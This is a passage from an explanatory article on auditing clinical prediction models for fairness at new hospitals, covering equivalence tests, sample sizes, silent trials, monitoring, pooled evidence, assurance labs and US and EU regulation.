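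Hospital B has no such warning when it reweights the pneumonia data. Both assumptions are consistent with 135 flags per 1,000 women, and they disagree about whether a gap exists. A few outcomes would settle which one is closer to the truth. If the hospital checked 30 flagged women for pneumonia, it would expect to find about 20 cases under stable risks and about 9 under stable signs. Thirty women are far too few to measure a fairness gap, but they are enough to reject a badly wrong estimate of one. (If both assumptions are wrong, neither estimate is reliable, however well one of them fits.)

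### Why "no significant gap" is the wrong test

A hospital that has outcomes for enough of its own patients can run the unchanged model on past records and measure the fairness gap directly. It then needs no assumptions about how it differs from the source hospital, although selective testing and wrong labels can still distort the result.

Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a study of a model's performance needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the rarer outcome category. That is too few for a fairness audit, given the minimum detectable differences calculated earlier.

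Many audits nevertheless conclude that a model is fair because they found no significant gap. This gives vendors a reason to collect less data, since small audits often miss real gaps. Suppose a model's true positive rate is about 70 percent and the true gap between two groups is 10 points. An audit with 33 patients with the outcome in each group would find no significant gap about 86 percent of the time. With 660 per group, that would happen about 2 percent of the time.

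An equivalence test removes this incentive by making the auditor show that the gap is small:

1. Before looking at the results, choose a margin, the largest gap that would be acceptable.
2. Measure the gap and calculate its 90 percent confidence interval.
3. Declare the groups equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin.

The interval is 90 percent instead of the usual 95 because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level, one for a gap in each direction. If the true gap is as large as the margin, the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is at most about 5 percent.

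The two tests can disagree in either direction. This table uses a 5-point margin and true positive rates near 70 percent:

| Patients with the outcome per group | Measured gap | 90% interval | Significant gap? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 points | −8 to 14 | No | Not shown |
| 1,440 | 1 point | −2 to 4 | No | Yes |
| 1,440 | 6 points | 3 to 9 | Yes | Not shown |
| 10,000 | 2 points | 1 to 3 | Yes | Yes |

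Under the usual test, the audit with 100 patients per group would count as evidence of fairness even though it can't exclude a gap of 14 points, and the audit with 10,000 would count as evidence of unfairness even though its gap is well within the margin.

The price is a much larger sample. If there is no true gap, the number of patients with the outcome needed in each group for an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence is

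**2 × TPR × (1 − TPR) × (1.645 + 1.28)² ÷ margin²**

With a true positive rate of 70 percent and a margin of 5 points, the hospital would need about 1,440 patients with the outcome in each group. At a base rate of 10 percent, that means the records of about 14,400 patients per group. The model can't pass with fewer than about 455 patients with the outcome per group, because the confidence interval would extend past the margin even if the measured gap were zero.

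Even a small true gap makes the test harder to pass. If the true gap is 2 points, the audit needs about 2,900 patients per group instead of 1,440. With a margin of 10 points and no true gap, it needs only about 360. A hospital that only wants to rule out worse performance for women can use a one-sided test with about 1,040 patients per group.

The margin should reflect what a gap does to patients, rather than what the available data can meet. If 200 women a year have the outcome at a hospital, a 5-point gap means the model misses 10 more of them than it would if it served them as well as men. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens to patients the model misses, so clinicians should choose the margin, and they should do so before anyone sees the results.

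An equivalence test at the new hospital doesn't require the gap there to match the gap in the source audit. If the gap was 12 points at hospital A and 1 point at hospital B, the audit result has not carried over, but the smaller gap is better for hospital B's patients.

### Silent trials and monitoring

Past records can misrepresent how a model will run in practice. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, point out that the live system may connect the model's inputs to different data fields, and that some data arrive too late to be used in a prediction. A laboratory result that a researcher finds in a patient's record may not have been there when the model needed it. If staff enter results later for one group of patients, the delay could create a gap between groups that an audit of past records would miss.

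In a silent trial, the model runs on live data and the hospital records its predictions without showing them to staff. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends this as a step between testing on past records and bedside use, because it checks the data and the workflow without affecting anyone's care. The outcomes are therefore still those of usual care, which makes the error rates easy to interpret.

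A silent trial can take years to collect enough deaths to measure a gap precisely. An intensive care unit that admits 200 patients a month, half of them women, and has a death rate of 10 percent would see about 10 deaths among women each month, so it would need 12 years to reach the 1,440 required for a 5-point margin. A silent trial of a few months is much better suited to finding missing inputs and badly wrong probabilities than to showing that a gap is small. A hospital can use past records to get a large enough sample, and the silent trial to check that the live model behaves as it did on those records.

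A silent trial also can't show how staff will act on the predictions. If staff respond faster to flags for one group than for another, a model with equal error rates would still lead to unequal care.

Monitoring a model in use covers the whole process, including the staff, but it makes the model's own error rates harder to measure because, as Van Calster and colleagues note, successfully treating high-risk patients prevents some of the outcomes the model predicted. Suppose 100 men and 100 women would deteriorate without the model, and the model flags 80 of each. Staff prevent deterioration in 40 of the flagged men but only 20 of the flagged women.

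| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorate, flagged | 40 | 60 |
| Deteriorate, not flagged | 20 | 20 |
| Measured true positive rate | 67% | 75% |

The monitor would report an 8-point gap in women's favor, although the model has the same true positive rate for men and women, and women receive less effective care. Lowering the threshold for men to close this gap would make the inequality worse. A monitoring report should therefore include error rates, what staff did after each flag, and how many patients in each group had the outcome.

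Monitoring is still necessary because a hospital can change the target cohort without changing the model. Davis, Walsh and Matheny followed a model that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. During its first year, about 19 patients needed screening for every one who went on to have the outcome. In February 2021 that number rose to 136 because the center had started applying the model to a much broader group of patients. Among the kind of patients the model had originally scored, the number was still about 22. A fairness audit from 2020 would have covered only some of the patients the model was scoring a year later.

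Some changes have more than one explanation. At the same center, actual readmissions may have begun to fall below the number another model predicted, which could mean that the model was becoming less accurate or that the hospital was getting better at preventing readmissions. Davis, Walsh and Matheny also list questions that have no agreed answer, including when a growing gap between groups should lead a hospital to switch a model off.

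### What a small hospital can do

Few hospitals have 1,440 patients with the outcome in each group. Davis, Walsh and Matheny suggest that small hospitals might monitor models together through health information exchanges, the networks hospitals already use to share records.

A pooled average may not describe any one hospital, so the hospitals should also measure how much the gap varies among them. Van Calster and colleagues show such variation in the overall performance of a covid-19 mortality model, which researchers tested on 24 cohorts in 16 countries. On average, deaths were 65 percent of the number the model predicted. The 95 percent prediction interval, the range to expect in a new cohort, ran from 23 to 189 percent. A hospital that knew only the average would have expected fewer deaths than the model predicted, but it might have seen nearly twice the predicted number.

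Fairness gaps can be summarized in the same way. Suppose ten hospitals have measured the same gap precisely, and it averages 4 points with a standard deviation of 3 points between hospitals. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average runs from about 2 to 6 points, but the prediction interval for an eleventh hospital runs from about −3 to 11. The eleventh hospital should use the prediction interval, though a summary of the evidence might well report only the confidence interval.

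The eleventh hospital can then combine the other hospitals' average with its own data, which statisticians call borrowing strength. Suppose it has 33 patients with the outcome in each group and measures a gap of 20 points, with a standard error of about 11. Because this measurement is so imprecise, it gets a weight of only about 7 percent, and the average gets the rest. The combined estimate is 5 points, with an interval from about −1 to 11.

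This answer is sensible if the eleventh hospital is typical of the group. If it isn't, the method will mostly hide a real problem, so a hospital with unusual patients or equipment should give its own data more weight than the formula does. The result also depends on how much the other hospitals vary. If their gaps had a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 3, the local data would get a weight of 44 percent and the combined estimate would be 11 points.

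Often the data leave the question unresolved. If each group has 33 patients with the outcome and the measured gap is 6 percentage points, the 95 percent interval runs from −16 to 28. A hospital can report that interval and the number of missed cases in each group, and other hospitals can add its counts to theirs. Summarizing the same data as "no evidence of bias" would be misleading.

The hospital must still decide whether to use the model, and that decision can depend on how staff respond to its flags. If a flag only prompts an extra check by a nurse and unflagged patients get the same care as before, an undetected gap means some groups benefit less. If staff give unflagged patients less attention, the same gap means some groups end up worse off than they would without the model. A hospital that can't measure the gap therefore has much better reason to accept the first use than the second.

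### Who should do the checking?

Youssef and colleagues want recurring local validation to replace external validation, in which researchers test a model on data from somewhere else. Each hospital would test the model before using it and repeat the test regularly. They argue that researchers choose outside datasets mostly for their availability, and that many models use inputs that reflect how a hospital operates. They would question how a readmission model could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, where patients and care are so different.

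Their main example is a sepsis model from Epic, a large vendor of hospital record systems. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83 from three health systems, but later studies found 0.60 to 0.64. Epic then announced that it would adjust a new version to each hospital's patients.

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, the published version of the argument, Youssef and colleagues write that local validation can "robustly assess" fairness. The data would come from the right patients, but most hospitals would have too few of them to detect a moderate gap between groups, and repeating a small audit every year doesn't help unless someone combines the results. Youssef and colleagues give evidence that small amounts of local data are useful for adjusting a model, but that takes less data than comparing its error rates between groups.

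Adjusting the model at every hospital also has a drawback. If 20 hospitals each fine-tune the same model, they end up with 20 different models and can no longer pool their counts as evidence about one model.

Van Calster and colleagues agree that a hospital should test a model locally before using it, but they want more outside testing, at many locations and over time, to show how much performance varies. In their view, no study ever makes a model "validated", because patients and measurements differ between places and keep changing. They also say that common pass marks, such as an AUROC above 0.7, have no scientific basis. Good results from dozens of varied hospitals would be reassuring but would not guarantee good results at the next one.

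For fairness audits, the second view seems more useful. As Youssef and colleagues argue, a single outside audit provides little information about a new hospital. But many outside audits show how much the gap varies, which a small hospital needs to know to interpret its own data. *From bedside to bench* similarly calls outside validation essential for any tool meant for use beyond the place that developed it, while accepting that no tool is ever fully validated.

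A third proposal is to test models centrally. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka, Saria and colleagues, 2024) called for a public-private network of laboratories that would test models and share reports on their performance across populations and sites. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit whose members include hospitals and technology companies, planned about 30 such laboratories and a public registry of report cards, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*.

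Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* describes the first service to open, a partnership between the company BeeKeeperAI and two medical schools, Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta. It planned to start with heart failure models but had none to test when it opened. Developers pay according to the data, time and computing they need, and a simple test can take a week or two. Developers also decide whether to publish their results, so hospitals may see mostly favorable ones. The service can't test a model on a customer hospital's own patients.

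BeeKeeperAI's chief executive, Michael Blum, says that hospitals would find it very hard, if not impossible, to do independent evaluation themselves. His company sells an alternative, but the sample sizes above support his claim, at least for small hospitals. The objection to central testing is that a nationally representative dataset gives only a national average. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* warns that a network that ignores local providers' needs and workflows will approve algorithms that fall short. It also says that leaving the work to local laboratories would disadvantage small hospitals, and that laboratories run by large AI developers would raise ethical problems.

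A hospital has reason to want both central and local testing because they check different things. A central laboratory can collect enough patients to measure gaps for small groups and, if it reports each site separately, the variation between hospitals. Only the hospital can check whether its data feed works, which patients get tested and how staff respond. Developers can contribute by testing at many sites, though they have a stake in the result. There is no public evidence yet that hospitals using any of these arrangements catch more unfair models.

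### What reporting standards ask

TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for papers about clinical prediction models, recommends that researchers describe differences between the development data and the evaluation data in setting, inclusion criteria, outcome and predictors. It also recommends reporting performance in key subgroups with confidence intervals. A paper that follows it gives a hospital most of what it needs to compare cohorts and judge whether the audit was large enough. But the checklist covers the patients in the study, so readers can't tell from it whether the result applies to patients elsewhere.

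The STANDING Together recommendations, which an international group published for health datasets, deal more fully with who is missing from the data. Under these recommendations, dataset creators should document which groups the dataset includes, how they recorded group membership and what biases they know about. Dataset users should identify groups at risk of harm, compare performance across them and report the dataset's limitations. These steps would help with the selection and labeling problems described earlier.

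Both are reporting guidelines and don't set a passing standard, and papers often follow such guidelines only partly. *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* describes a ten-point quality checklist for imaging AI. Studies averaged about 5.6 on it, and the validation items were frequently incomplete.

### What the law asks

US rules are about to require less information from developers. Since January 2025, federally certified record systems that supply predictive tools have had to give users 31 "source attributes", often called a model card. These cover the tool's intended patients, training data, validation, performance and monitoring, including any fairness results the developer has on outside data. In October 2026, the health department's technology office, ONC (previously ASTP), issued a final rule, HTI-5. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that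 from December 28 the rule removes both the model card requirement and developers' duty to manage the risks of these tools.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards and that the cards burdened developers. When it proposed the removal, it also said it had no public evidence that the cards had led to tests of deployed algorithms on local data, according to Healthcare Dive. The requirement had then applied for less than a year, which is a short time for such evidence to appear. Most public comments opposed the removal, and some replied that the real readers were the committees that choose and oversee a hospital's software. That is a fair reply, because anyone deciding whether to reuse an audit needs a description of the training data, even if a bedside clinician has little use for it.

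A hospital that buys a model with a favorable audit must still follow the health department's nondiscrimination rule, and it can't transfer that duty to the vendor. The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections* explains that organizations under the rule must take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination when they use AI and other decision tools in care. But the rule doesn't require a local audit or set a sample size. The duty to look for risky tools applies to those that use characteristics such as race, sex or age as inputs, and a model can have a large gap between groups without using any of these.

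The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI that counts as a medical device. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that developers test on data representative of the intended patients and report performance by subgroup. Each hospital still has to check the AI on its own patients. Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner, said in 2024 that people who want to know whether AI works must validate it where they use it, according to Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024). Nonalgorithmic notes that many decision tools inside record systems fall outside the FDA's device review. For those tools, the nondiscrimination rule will be the only federal minimum once HTI-5 takes effect.

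The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring evidence about the new site. Developers of high-risk systems must use data that reflect the geographical, contextual and functional setting of intended use, as far as the system's purpose requires. Hospitals must monitor the system and ensure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. For AI in medical devices, the act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028. The requirement for representativeness applies to the data, so a developer could meet it with a dataset that resembles a hospital's patients without measuring fairness gaps at that hospital.

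A US hospital that wants the information in the model card will have to ask for it in its contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask again with every model update. For a fairness audit, the most useful terms would be counts of how many patients with and without the outcome the model flagged in each group at each test site, the rules for including patients, and the right to run a silent trial and share the results. The hospital should also ask what it may do if it finds a gap. Davis, Walsh and Matheny warn that some licenses forbid local recalibration or retraining, so a hospital could find a problem and have no way to fix it except to stop using the model.
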